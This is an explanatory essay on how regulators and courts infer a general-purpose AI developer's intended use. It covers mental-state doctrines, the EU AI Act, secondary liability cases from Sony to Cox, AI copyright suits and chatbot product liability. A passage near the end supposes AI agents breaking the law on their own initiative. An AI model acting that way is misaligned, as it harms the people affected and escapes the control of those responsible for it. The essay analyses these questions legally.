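# How regulators and courts can infer a general-purpose AI developer's intended use

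## What does "intended use" mean when a model can do almost anything?

A product's intended use is the use its maker means it to have, as regulators and courts infer it from the evidence. Many legal duties depend on it. A company that sells a reading lamp takes on many more duties if it sells the same lamp as a treatment for a skin disease, because the lamp is then a medical device.

The idea of intended use fits general-purpose AI models badly. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks and were not built for a single application. The developer (the organisation that trains the model or puts it on the market) may have had no particular use in mind, or several that it never advertised. Regulators and courts then have to infer from indirect evidence what the model is for.

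A hypothetical company, Larkfield, trains a text-and-image model and sells access to it as a chatbot "for everyday questions, writing and pictures". Employers paste in job applications and ask for a ranked shortlist. People describe their symptoms and ask which medicine to take and how much. Some users upload a photograph of a classmate or an actor and ask for a sexual image of that person, and the chatbot produces one. Larkfield's advertising mentions none of these uses, and its terms of service forbid the sexual images.

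Whether Larkfield intended any of this matters differently in different branches of law. In product regulation, intended use determines which rules a maker must satisfy. Under the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a system for screening job applicants would face strict obligations and a spam filter would not, as Tech Policy Press explained in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Secondary liability is liability for a wrong that someone else commits directly. One of its two forms in US copyright law, contributory liability, requires proof that a provider intended its service to be used for infringement, and after the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), knowledge alone does not establish that intent. In product liability, where an injured person sues over a defective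 product, courts consider not only the intended use but also the uses the maker should have foreseen. In export control, a company may need a government licence for an otherwise unrestricted item if it knows the recipient will use the item for a forbidden purpose, such as making chemical weapons.

### Purpose, knowledge, wilful blindness and foreseeability

In ordinary speech, "intended" covers several mental states that lawyers distinguish. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes, sets out the standard American definitions. A person acts purposely towards a result when causing it is his "conscious object". He acts knowingly when he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it, whether or not he wants it. In an example from the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Second Draft of Report No. 2*, a campaigner against child labour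 blows up a factory that depends on it, practically certain that the night guard will die but wishing that he would not. The campaigner acts purposely towards the factory's destruction but only knowingly towards the guard's death.

With a few million users, a company like Larkfield can be practically certain that somebody will ask about a dose of medicine, even if nobody at the company wants that business. That makes this general kind of knowledge easy to prove. Knowing that a particular clinic asks such questions every morning is more specific, and much legal argument concerns how specific the knowledge has to be.

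Under the Supreme Court's test for patent cases in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a rival's deep fryer in a foreign market, where the fryer carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, but did not tell him about the copying. The Court found that Pentalpha met both conditions and treated it as having known of the patent.

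The second condition keeps the doctrine narrow by excluding recklessness, where a person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway, and negligence, where a person should have known of the risk but did not. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk, and the justices rejected that test because it involved no active effort to stay ignorant. Larkfield would not be wilfully blind merely because it had never studied what employers do with its chatbot. It might be if early figures suggested heavy use in recruitment and a manager told the analysts to stop counting.

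Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable maker should expect ordinary people to do with a product, not on the actual maker's state of mind. A chair maker should expect people to stand on its chairs to reach high shelves, even if no one at the firm ever thought of it.

Larkfield's sexual images could meet each of these conditions in turn. They are foreseeable as soon as the company releases an image tool that accepts photographs of people. Knowledge begins with the first credible complaints, or with a decision not to open them. Purpose requires more, such as proof that the company wanted the subscriptions the images brought in.

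### Objective intent, and the intent of a company

Subjective intent is what a person had in mind, while objective intent is what an outsider would infer from the person's acts and statements, without any finding about private thoughts. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) illustrates the objective approach with *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case. Zehmer had signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer to the buyer.

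American regulators take a similar approach to medical devices. *Meaning of intended uses*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the term as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a product's labelling. Officials may infer that intent from what those people say, from the product's design or composition, or from the circumstances in which they distribute it.

Even where a statute requires subjective intent, a court has to infer it from outward evidence. The subjective and objective standards give different results when the defendant has good evidence of a private belief that contradicts appearances. Under the objective standard, such evidence would not have let Zehmer keep his farm. Under the *Model Penal Code*, by contrast, awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge unless the person "actually believes that it does not exist", so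 an honest mistake remains a defence.

American courts have convicted companies of crimes for more than a century, even though a company has no private thoughts. Gervais and Nay describe two ways courts decide what a company intended or knew. A court may impute to the company the state of mind of someone who acts for it. If Larkfield's head of sales sets out to win recruiters as customers, the court can treat that as the company's aim. Or a court may add together what several employees know. Suppose one Larkfield analyst knows that employers paste in applications, an engineer knows that the model marks down older candidates, and a lawyer knows that age discrimination is unlawful. None of them knows all three facts, but the court can find that the company does.

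Aggregation is less convincing as a way to prove purpose. Combining what different people know gives fuller knowledge, but the separate wishes of people who have never discussed them do not obviously amount to a plan. Better evidence of Larkfield's purpose would be a person or committee with authority who wanted the use and acted on that wish.

Gervais and Nay call corporate intent a legal fiction and do not regard that as a defect. They treat legal intent as a tool. Contract courts use it to decide which promises bind, criminal courts to grade blame, and courts hearing injury claims to identify conduct that deserves heavier duties. In an injury claim, a court may find intent where the defendant knew with substantial certainty that harm would follow, even if he did not desire it. Gervais and Nay are chiefly concerned with AI systems that act autonomously, and they want the people and firms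 behind such systems to be responsible for them. But their account also explains how the same facts about Larkfield could amount to intent before one tribunal and not before another.

If judges may shape intent to suit the purpose of a rule, a developer gets little warning of what it must avoid. Gervais and Nay answer that fairness and proportionality still limit what a court can justify. That answer is reasonable for contracts and injury claims but weaker for crimes, where the *Model Penal Code* definitions depend on what a person actually wanted or was aware of. Gervais and Nay themselves warn that stretching the concept of a guilty mind too far would damage the credibility of criminal law.

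### From what a model can do to what it is for

People usually infer a product's purpose from what it can do. A corkscrew can pull corks, and nobody would give it that shape for another reason, so we conclude that its maker designed it for that use. This reasoning works best for products that do one or two things well, and American courts had already limited it for versatile machines. According to the Congressional Research Service, since the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on Sony's video recorder, courts may not presume an intent to infringe copyright solely from the design or distribution of a product with substantial lawful uses.

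The video recorder was at least designed to record, whereas general-purpose models acquire abilities that nobody designed. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, gave the example of chess. OpenAI had not set out to teach the game to GPT-4, its leading model at the time, but GPT-4 could play it poorly, probably because its training text included descriptions of chess games. Other researchers got a language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a statistical program that American judges and probation officers have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Developers regularly discover abilities in their own models that they did not expect. If Larkfield's chatbot can rank job applicants, it may have acquired that ability from its training text without anyone designing it to do so.

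Boine, a legal scholar, and Rolnick, a computer scientist, wrote while EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act. They mainly criticized its reliance on "intended purpose", the EU's term for the use that a provider intends. The drafters took the concept from product safety law, where it works well. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders use for reinforcement and drainage. A manufacturer follows one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. It can choose its market first and then make a fabric that complies.

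The drafters assumed that AI providers would also choose a purpose before building a system. The draft listed recruitment as a high-risk use. It required the provider of a high-risk system to use data suited to the people on whom it meant the system to be used, and to reach a level of accuracy appropriate to the purpose. Larkfield could hardly have done either if it learned about the employers only after training. It also couldn't have prepared for every possible use in advance, because there are too many, and separate data and methods for each would defeat the point of a general model.

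This argument is persuasive about timing, but less so where Boine and Rolnick describe general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose. They note that a developer could greatly improve GPT-4's chess by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of chess data. A developer that made that effort would have given good evidence of a purpose, even though the model remained as general as before.

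Two blanket rules are available for a model that can do almost anything, that its maker intends every use or that it intends none in particular, and both have unattractive results. Under the first, Larkfield became a supplier of recruitment software and a manufacturer of medical devices on the day of its launch, and it intended the sexual images too. Under the second, Larkfield escapes every duty that depends on intended use, even if its sales staff eagerly court recruiters in private. The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate legislation, proposed the second rule in November 2021, writing that general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", but had reversed course by May 2022. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) recounts that, as large general-purpose models spread, lawmakers added a parallel set of rules for them alongside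 a framework built around particular contexts of use. The original framework still requires someone to work out what a given provider intended.

### Comparing one piece of evidence with another

If a model's capability is weak evidence of its developer's purpose, a likelihood ratio measures how weak. The ratio is the probability of finding a piece of evidence if the developer had the purpose, divided by the probability of finding it if the developer did not. Multiplying the prior odds that the developer had the purpose by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

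Suppose, for illustration, that developers intended 100 of 10,000 general-purpose models, or 1%, for screening job applicants. If 95% of those 100 models can rank applicants, and 90% of the other 9,900 can too, then 9,005 models have the ability, and 95 of them were intended for screening. An investigator who learns that a model can rank applicants should therefore raise the probability that it was intended for screening from 1% to about 1.1%.

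Now suppose the investigator finds an advertisement aimed at recruiters, and that developers ran such advertisements for 60% of the models they meant for screening and 2% of the rest. If 1% of models are again meant for screening, then out of 10,000 models, 60 meant for screening and 198 others were advertised this way. The probability that this model was meant for screening therefore rises from 1% to about 23%.

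| Evidence | Found where the purpose exists | Found where it does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of purpose, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can rank applicants | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 1.1% |
| An advertisement to recruiters | 60% | 2% | 30 | 23% |
| No such advertisement | 40% | 98% | 0.41 | 0.4% |

Courts do not calculate this ratio, and nobody has the data to do so. It only makes the comparison clear. Among models with the purpose, the ability is far more common than the advertisement, but it is much weaker evidence of the purpose because nearly every other model has it too. Judges have reached a similar view of advertising. In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), a case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court treated advertising or solicitation as the classic instance of inducement, meaning active steps to encourage another person to commit a wrong.

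A probability of 23% would not win an ordinary civil case, in which the claimant has to show that a fact is more likely than not. A claimant starting from 1% would need evidence with a combined ratio above 99. A second item as strong as the advertisement, and independent of it, would raise the probability to about 90%. But independent evidence is hard to find. If the advertisement exists, an internal memo planning it probably does too, so a court that had already seen the advertisement would learn little from the memo.

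## When is a toolmaker treated as intending its users' wrongs?

People who suffer a wrong sometimes sue the company whose product was used to commit it, because the wrongdoers may be hard to find or so numerous that suing them one at a time achieves little. But the company did not commit the wrong itself, and American courts have usually held it responsible only if it meant to help the wrongdoers. Many of the leading cases concern copyright.

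In *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court held a company liable when buyers used its films to infringe an author's copyright. The company had expected that use and advertised the films for it. The Court added that "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of a buyer's unlawful plans would not have been enough. Most later disputes concern evidence that falls between advertising a wrongful use and merely knowing about it.

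### From video recorders to file sharing

The Court faced a harder case in *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984), which concerned the Betamax, Sony's home video recorder. An owner could record a television programme to watch later, which the Court considered lawful, or copy programmes and sell them, which was unlawful. A lower court had held Sony liable, finding that infringement was the machine's main or most conspicuous use and that the machine was not suitable for any substantial lawful use.

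The Supreme Court reversed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court borrowed a principle from patent law about staple articles of commerce, meaning ordinary goods with many uses. A company that sells such a product is not liable for its buyers' infringements if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The justices also found no precedent in copyright law for holding a seller liable because it should have known that some customers would make illegal copies. Almost any general-purpose AI model would pass the Betamax test, since people use these models for lawful tasks such as writing letters and summarizing reports.

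*Grokster*, the 2005 case about file-sharing software, showed the limits of that protection. The software, which passed files directly between users' computers, had lawful uses, but people mostly used it to exchange copyrighted music and films. The appeals court had read *Sony* as defining the full scope of contributory liability. The Supreme Court rejected that reading, explaining that a court need not ignore other evidence of intent just because a product has lawful uses.

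The distributors had also advertised to users of earlier infringing services, particularly Napster, and had chosen not to build filters to screen out infringing files. Their income depended on heavy use of the software, so they earned more as infringement grew. Given this and the other evidence, the Court held that a jury could find them liable for inducement.

The advertising was the strongest of these facts, because a company looking for lawful customers had little reason to seek them among Napster's users. The other two would also be true of many innocent companies. Filters cost money and work imperfectly, and most businesses earn more when more people use their products. A missing filter alone therefore has a likelihood ratio not far above 1, and the Court warned in a footnote that failing to take steps against infringement could not by itself establish contributory liability. The missing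 filter is stronger evidence once a claimant has shown that the company courted infringers, because such a company has an obvious motive for leaving it out.

### Aiding and abetting

Outside copyright, claimants often rely on aiding and abetting. Under this common-law (judge-made) doctrine, a person who deliberately helps with someone else's wrong shares responsibility for it. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine twice in the three years before *Cox* and rejected the claim both times.

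In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the plaintiffs sued social media companies over a terrorist attack by ISIS. They alleged that the companies knowingly hosted posts ISIS used to spread propaganda, recruit members and raise money, that the companies' algorithms promoted those posts, and that the companies did too little to find and remove the accounts. The US Supreme Court held that an aider must take part in a wrong "consciously and culpably", so as to help make it succeed. Nothing in the complaint suggested that ISIS had received "any special treatment". The algorithms matched posts to likely viewers regardless of subject, and the Court found that running such a system for everyone was too remote from the attack to count as taking part in it.

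*Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) involved conduct closer to a manufacturer's ordinary business. Mexico sued American gun makers over drug cartel violence, alleging that they had aided the illegal sales that supplied the cartels with guns. The Court had "little doubt" that some illegal sales took place and that the makers knew it. But Mexico accused the whole industry of helping unnamed dealers, without identifying particular criminal sales. For an accusation that general, the Court required plausible allegations of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance".

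Mexico's complaint did not meet that standard. The makers sold to distributors, which they did not control, and the distributors sold to dealers. Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers knew or could find out which dealers supplied the cartels. It also had not alleged that the makers treated unlawful sellers any differently from lawful ones.

Both cases ended before trial, at a stage when judges assume that a complaint's factual allegations are true. The plaintiffs lost because their allegations, even if proven, were not enough. A claimant would have a stronger case if there were signs that the company favoured wrongdoers over its other customers. Larkfield's chatbot makes sexual images for anyone who asks, which is careless but does not favour any group of users. If Larkfield raised the daily limit for the accounts that made the most sexual images, it would be much harder to describe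 the company as indifferent.

### *Cox* and the billion-dollar verdict

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony Music Entertainment and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal file sharing to particular internet connections. Over roughly two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices about its subscribers' connections. The music companies then sued Cox for continuing to serve subscribers after it knew that people had used their connections to infringe copyright.

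Cox responded to these notices in stages. It sent a warning after the second notice about an account. After further notices, it suspended access until the subscriber responded to the warning, and later until the subscriber called and heard another warning. After 13 notices, Cox could end the subscriber's service. Cox claimed that this system stopped 98% of the infringement MarkMonitor identified.

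The music companies described the same system as a sham. Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in the period, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The companies also had statements from Cox employees who complained about the notices and preferred to keep the subscribers' money. The jury awarded them $1 billion for 10,017 works, or almost $100,000 each. An appeals court threw out the damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement. It reasoned that supplying a product while knowing the recipient will use it to infringe is culpable enough to make the supplier liable.

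On 25 March 2026, all nine justices voted to reverse. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a copyright owner can prove the intent needed for contributory liability in only two ways. The owner can show that the provider induced the infringement by actively encouraging it "through specific acts", or that it supplied a service tailored to infringement, meaning one without substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Both routes have close counterparts in the patent statute.

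Cox had done neither. The music companies had no evidence that it promoted infringement, and its warnings and suspensions suggested the opposite. Internet access also has many lawful uses. The appeals court had therefore created a third form of liability, and Thomas was "loath to expand" the judge-made law of secondary liability beyond the Court's precedents. Lower courts had allowed claimants to succeed by proving that a defendant knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, observed that the majority had apparently rejected this standard, which appeals courts had used for more than 50 years.

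Under *Cox*, a claimant can prove intent only by pointing to an act of encouragement or to a service with no substantial lawful use. An employee's preference for revenue over enforcement does not help a claimant who can show neither, though it may be decent evidence of what the company wanted. Thomas mentioned the employees' remarks when he described the parties' arguments, but not when he explained why Cox should win. "Intent" in this branch of law has therefore become partly a description of conduct, and a developer could privately welcome infringing customers without being treated as intending their infringement.

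The status of the other two facts in *Grokster* is less clear. Thomas's summary of the case covers the distributors' marketing and the "principal object" of their business models, but not the missing filters. He did not overrule any part of *Grokster*, and a court could still use a missing filter to interpret an ambiguous advertisement. The rule makes it fairly clear what companies should avoid, although Bloomberg Law's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* warned that it may be harder to apply than to state.

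### Justice Sotomayor's objection

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but not with the majority's reasons. She thought the Court had ruled out theories of liability that its earlier cases had deliberately left open. In *Grokster*, the Court had said that *Sony* did not displace other theories of secondary liability or rule out those derived from the common law, which include aiding and abetting. She wrote that the majority had not meaningfully explained why copyright owners could no longer use that theory.

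Sotomayor also accused the majority of undoing a bargain that Congress struck in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. That law gives internet providers a "safe harbor", or protection from certain secondary claims, if they adopt and reasonably implement a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. A provider that faces no liability doesn't need the safe harbor. Sotomayor imagined a customer who tells a shop that a more scrupulous provider has just cut him off after years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the shop can sell him a connection without risk. Cox's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbor would no longer be of any use to a company in Cox's position.

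Thomas answered that the 1998 law only creates defences. It imposes no liability on providers that serve known infringers, and it says that failing to qualify for the safe harbor must not count against a provider's other defences. That is a sound reading of the text, but it does not explain why Congress would have offered protection from a risk that did not exist.

Google's early response to the ruling bears on her warning. Textbook publishers suing Google over advertisements for counterfeit books had asked to see the infringement notices it received from others. Google then abandoned its safe-harbor defence, and the judge held that the request no longer mattered, as Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026) reported. This suggests that *Cox* can reduce the evidence available to claimants as well as the number of ways they can win, though it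 does not show that Google has stopped acting on notices.

Sotomayor's test would still have required intent, but unlike the majority, she would have let a court infer it from sufficiently specific knowledge, under tort law's principle of substantial certainty. In her example, someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. A court could find that the person who supplied the gun intentionally aided the shooting, even if he did not want it to happen.

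Cox was not liable under this test because it did not know who would infringe. A notice identified a connection but not the person using it, who in a family home might be any member of the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Some of Cox's customers were themselves small internet providers with thousands of users, and Sotomayor compared these providers to the distributors in the gun case. Cox knew that somebody would infringe again, but she thought it unreasonable to infer from this that Cox meant to help.

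AI developers often run their chatbots on their own servers, where they receive each request, generate each answer, and can usually connect both to an account. If the same account has asked Larkfield's chatbot for a sexual image of the same classmate every day for a month, Larkfield has much better information about that user than a notice about a household's internet connection would provide. On Sotomayor's approach, this difference could decide a case. Under the majority's rule, it would not matter in a copyright claim unless the developer had also encouraged the infringing use or built a service with no substantial lawful use.

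### The claims against AI companies after *Cox*

Before the ruling, copyright owners had brought contributory claims against several AI companies, and most of those claims relied on knowledge. *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) sets out the three routes then open to claimants in New York: inducement, a product tailored to infringement, and knowledge combined with a material contribution. The New York Times had taken the third, alleging that if people infringed its copyright through the output of OpenAI's models, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft had materially contributed. In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York allowed that claim to proceed in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025).

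After *Cox*, OpenAI asked Stein to reject the Times's contributory infringement claim. The Times did not defend the claim and withdrew it on 25 June 2026. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) reported the withdrawal and noted that music publishers had already dropped their secondary claims against Anthropic. The website's later article, *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits*, added the Advance Local plaintiffs to those who had dropped such claims. Its author expected most of the remaining claims to end the same way, because an AI model that can produce lawful works is not "tailored" to infringement.

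The Times also tried to replace its old theory with new ones against Microsoft alone. It proposed to allege that Microsoft had built a platform exclusively for OpenAI, designed it specifically for training OpenAI's models, and supplied copyrighted works through it. Under these theories, the infringer was OpenAI rather than ChatGPT's users, and Microsoft had both induced the infringement and provided a service tailored to it.

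Stein refused to let the newspaper add these allegations. *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (Whitford, 2026) reported in early August that Stein found the Times and a group of regional newspapers had not justified changing their case so late. He did not decide whether a platform built for one customer can be a tailored service. He permanently dismissed the old claims about users. Ziff Davis, another publisher in the litigation, had claims about newer models, including GPT-5, that the court had earlier put on hold, and Stein left those open, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). In September, Microsoft (2026) asked him to dismiss the parallel claim in the book authors' cases too.

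These withdrawals are good evidence of how experienced lawyers read *Cox*, but they are not rulings on whether any developer intended infringement. They also do not affect claims of direct liability. A publisher that accuses OpenAI of copying its articles to train a model does not need to prove what OpenAI intended its users to do, because the claim is about OpenAI's own conduct.

A few contributory infringement claims have moved forward. Hours after the *Cox* decision, a California judge let a group of authors add one against Meta, which they accuse of uploading pirated books to others while downloading them for itself, MLex reported. Another court declined to dismiss a claim over scripts in an NVIDIA toolkit that allegedly fetched a dataset containing books, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox*. Both claims concern how companies obtained or supplied training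 data, not what the public does with a finished model.

### The dispute over Midjourney

The studios' case against Midjourney, which sells an image generator, concerns the public's use of a finished model. Disney, Universal and other film companies sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed a few months later. Universal had also sued Sony over the Betamax and lost. The studios object that Midjourney's service produces convincing images of characters from franchises such as *Star Wars*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, Midjourney replied that it cannot actively police tens of millions of users and relies on copyright owners to send it notices.

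In July 2026, Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim without a trial. It argued that a provider is not liable merely because some users use its service to infringe, and that the studios had not alleged that it affirmatively encouraged infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026) reported that Midjourney also said there was no evidence that it had displayed copyrighted material or urged users to produce it.

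The studios responded that *Cox* still permits claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. They said their complaints were "replete with allegations" that Midjourney intended to facilitate infringement, as quoted in MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney replied that those allegations were unreasonable inferences and complaints about other people's conduct, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). The motion was still pending before Judge Kronstadt in mid-October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026).

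The studios are right that inducement survives, but "intent to facilitate" is looser than the majority's "specific acts" of encouragement, and the motion may depend on the difference. If the allegations amount to a capable model, general knowledge and weak filters, then *Cox* and the *Grokster* footnote favour Midjourney. If they include Midjourney's own use of the studios' characters to attract subscribers, they resemble the advertising in *Grokster*. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reports that an inducement claim against Stability AI, another maker of image generators, survived an early challenge that year. That judge was not working under the *Cox* rule, but *Cox* preserved inducement as one route to liability.

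The studios also have a fallback theory, vicarious liability, which they complain Midjourney's motion ignores. A company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the company need not know about the particular infringement, and a claimant need not prove intent. The appeals court rejected this theory against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. Midjourney also sells subscriptions, so the studios may struggle to show a direct profit. They should find it easier to show control, since Midjourney's own system generates every image, while an internet provider only carries the traffic.

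### Crimes, and harms other than copying

Criminal law also requires more than general knowledge. In *Taamneh*, the Court took its definition of aiding from two criminal cases, *Nye & Nissen v. United States* (1949) and *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). That definition requires a helper to take some affirmative act "with the intent of facilitating the offense's commission". The *Model Penal Code* similarly requires an accomplice to have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime. In the gun makers' case, the Court observed that routine activity that occasionally assists a crime is unlikely to count as aiding and abetting.

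Suppose Larkfield operates in a state where making a sexual image of a real person without consent is a crime. The company offers one chatbot to everybody and knows that some customers will use it to commit that crime. A prosecutor who could prove only this would probably fail. Now suppose a manager learns that one customer is producing such images for sale, and switches off the image filter for that account because the customer has threatened to leave. The prosecutor could then show that the manager deliberately gave a known offender a favour that no other customer received. Even if the manager said he cared only about the subscription, a jury could reasonably conclude that he meant the customer to succeed, because he kept the subscription by making the crime easier.

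The two-route rule in *Cox* does not automatically apply to claims about fraud, harassment or sexual images. Thomas derived it from copyright precedents and the silence of the Copyright Act, while a court hearing one of these claims would start from a different statute or from the common law. There, a developer's detailed knowledge of a particular wrongdoer could support an inference of intent, as Sotomayor described. Legislators can also set a lower standard, such as knowledge, for harms they consider serious enough. A narrower principle, shared by *Cox*, *Taamneh* and the gun makers' case, is more likely to apply to such claims. In all three, the Court refused to infer intent from the fact that a company served the general public, knew that some customers would misuse its product, and did too little to stop them.

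Generative AI also raises a difficulty absent from these cases, because the model composes the text or image itself, whereas a video recorder copies what its owner chooses to record. If the output is unlawful, a claimant may be able to argue that the developer committed the wrong directly, without proving that the developer intended to help a user. The Congressional Research Service describes *Cox* as an obstacle to suing technology companies "that do not themselves infringe", and developers and claimants disagree about whether companies offering generative AI belong in that group.

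Secondary liability fits even less well when no user asked for the harmful act. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann could imagine lawyers citing *Cox* in disputes about "errant AI actors" that nobody intentionally designed to stray. But a developer can only aid a wrong that somebody else commits, and when an AI agent breaks the law on its own initiative, there may be no such person. The injured party would then have to show that the developer itself did wrong, for instance by selling a product whose misbehaviour it should have foreseen.

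## When does foreseeable use count as well as intended use?

Product liability covers uses that a maker should have foreseen as well as uses the maker intended, so it appeals to people who blame a chatbot for an injury but have no evidence of what its developer intended. It also worries developers, because they can foresee almost any use of a general-purpose model.

### Three kinds of defect

American courts distinguish three kinds of product defect. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, defines each of them. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a chair that leaves the factory with a cracked leg. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without that change. Inadequate warnings also make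 a product defective if reasonable warnings or instructions would have reduced its foreseeable risks.

In a manufacturing claim, the court compares the chair with the maker's own specification, so it needs to know what the maker intended to build. In a design claim, the court considers both what the chair is for and other foreseeable uses, such as standing on the seat. A maker may also have to warn people about a foreseeable use it never wanted.

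Manufacturing defects are probably rare in AI models, since customers generally receive identical copies. Suppose Larkfield trains its chatbot never to suggest more than the maximum dose of a medicine, but the chatbot sometimes does. Although the chatbot departs from what Larkfield intended, every other copy does too, so a court would probably treat the fault as a design defect.

### Two car crashes

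Some American courts once limited a manufacturer's duty to the product's intended use. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), a widow sued after another car hit the side of her husband's Chevrolet station wagon at an intersection and the side collapsed, killing him. The car had an X-shaped frame without side rails, and she argued that General Motors should have foreseen such collisions and designed for them. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a car's intended purpose does not include collisions, even if the manufacturer can foresee them. The court noted that General Motors also knew people might drive its cars into water, but nobody suggested that it had to fit them with pontoons.

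Judge Kiley dissented. More than 45,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year, and he thought a carmaker owed buyers reasonable protection in accidents that careful driving could not prevent. He also pointed to an advertisement for a different General Motors model, the 1959 Oldsmobile, that promoted its side rails as added protection against impacts. The advertisement is decent evidence that General Motors designed some of its cars with collisions in mind.

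Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit reached the opposite result. Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair when a head-on collision thrust the steering mechanism into his head. According to his complaint, the solid steering shaft began 2.7 inches in front of the front tyres and ended directly in front of the driver. General Motors argued that it only had to make a car fit for its intended use, transport.

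The court kept the phrase "intended use" but read it broadly enough to cover crashes, which are "statistically inevitable" on crowded roads even though people do not buy cars to crash them. The judges cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars would at some time be in an accident that injured or killed someone. They held that a manufacturer that knows this must use reasonable care to make the injuries less severe.

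The Eighth Circuit also limited this duty. A carmaker did not have to build a car that was accident-proof or could float, and it had to pay only for the additional injury that its design caused. The court kept the usual rule protecting makers when a use is both unintended and unforeseeable. Makers had to warn of hidden dangers but not of obvious ones, such as the sharpness of a knife.

Most courts followed *Larsen*. The Seventh Circuit did so in *Huff v. White Motor Corp* (1977), abandoning its own rule from *Evans*. The case concerned a truck driver who died of burns after his fuel tank ruptured in a crash. *Larsen* was a negligence case, in which the claimant has to show a lack of reasonable care, but the court in *Huff* applied strict liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defect even if it was careful.

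The reasoning in *Larsen* applies easily to a chatbot with millions of users. Larkfield cannot choose to have only calm and healthy users, just as General Motors could not choose to have its cars driven only on empty roads. Larkfield may want people to ask its chatbot for recipes and holiday plans, but some of those who do will be children, and some will be ill or suicidal.

### *Garcia* and the chatbot cases

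Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for conversations with AI characters, and he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, alleging that he had become addicted to the app and fallen in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided which of Garcia's claims could go forward. Like the Supreme Court in *Taamneh*, she ruled on allegations before any trial, so her order contains no findings about what caused the boy's death.

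The defendants argued that product liability did not apply because Character.AI was a service. Courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, and they had rejected product liability claims about video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a man hit by a Lyft driver sued, because he claimed the app's design had distracted the driver.

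Conway applied the same distinction. Garcia objected to what the characters had said about sex and suicide, and also to the app's design. The app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. Conway allowed the product claims to proceed so far as they arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". She also declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

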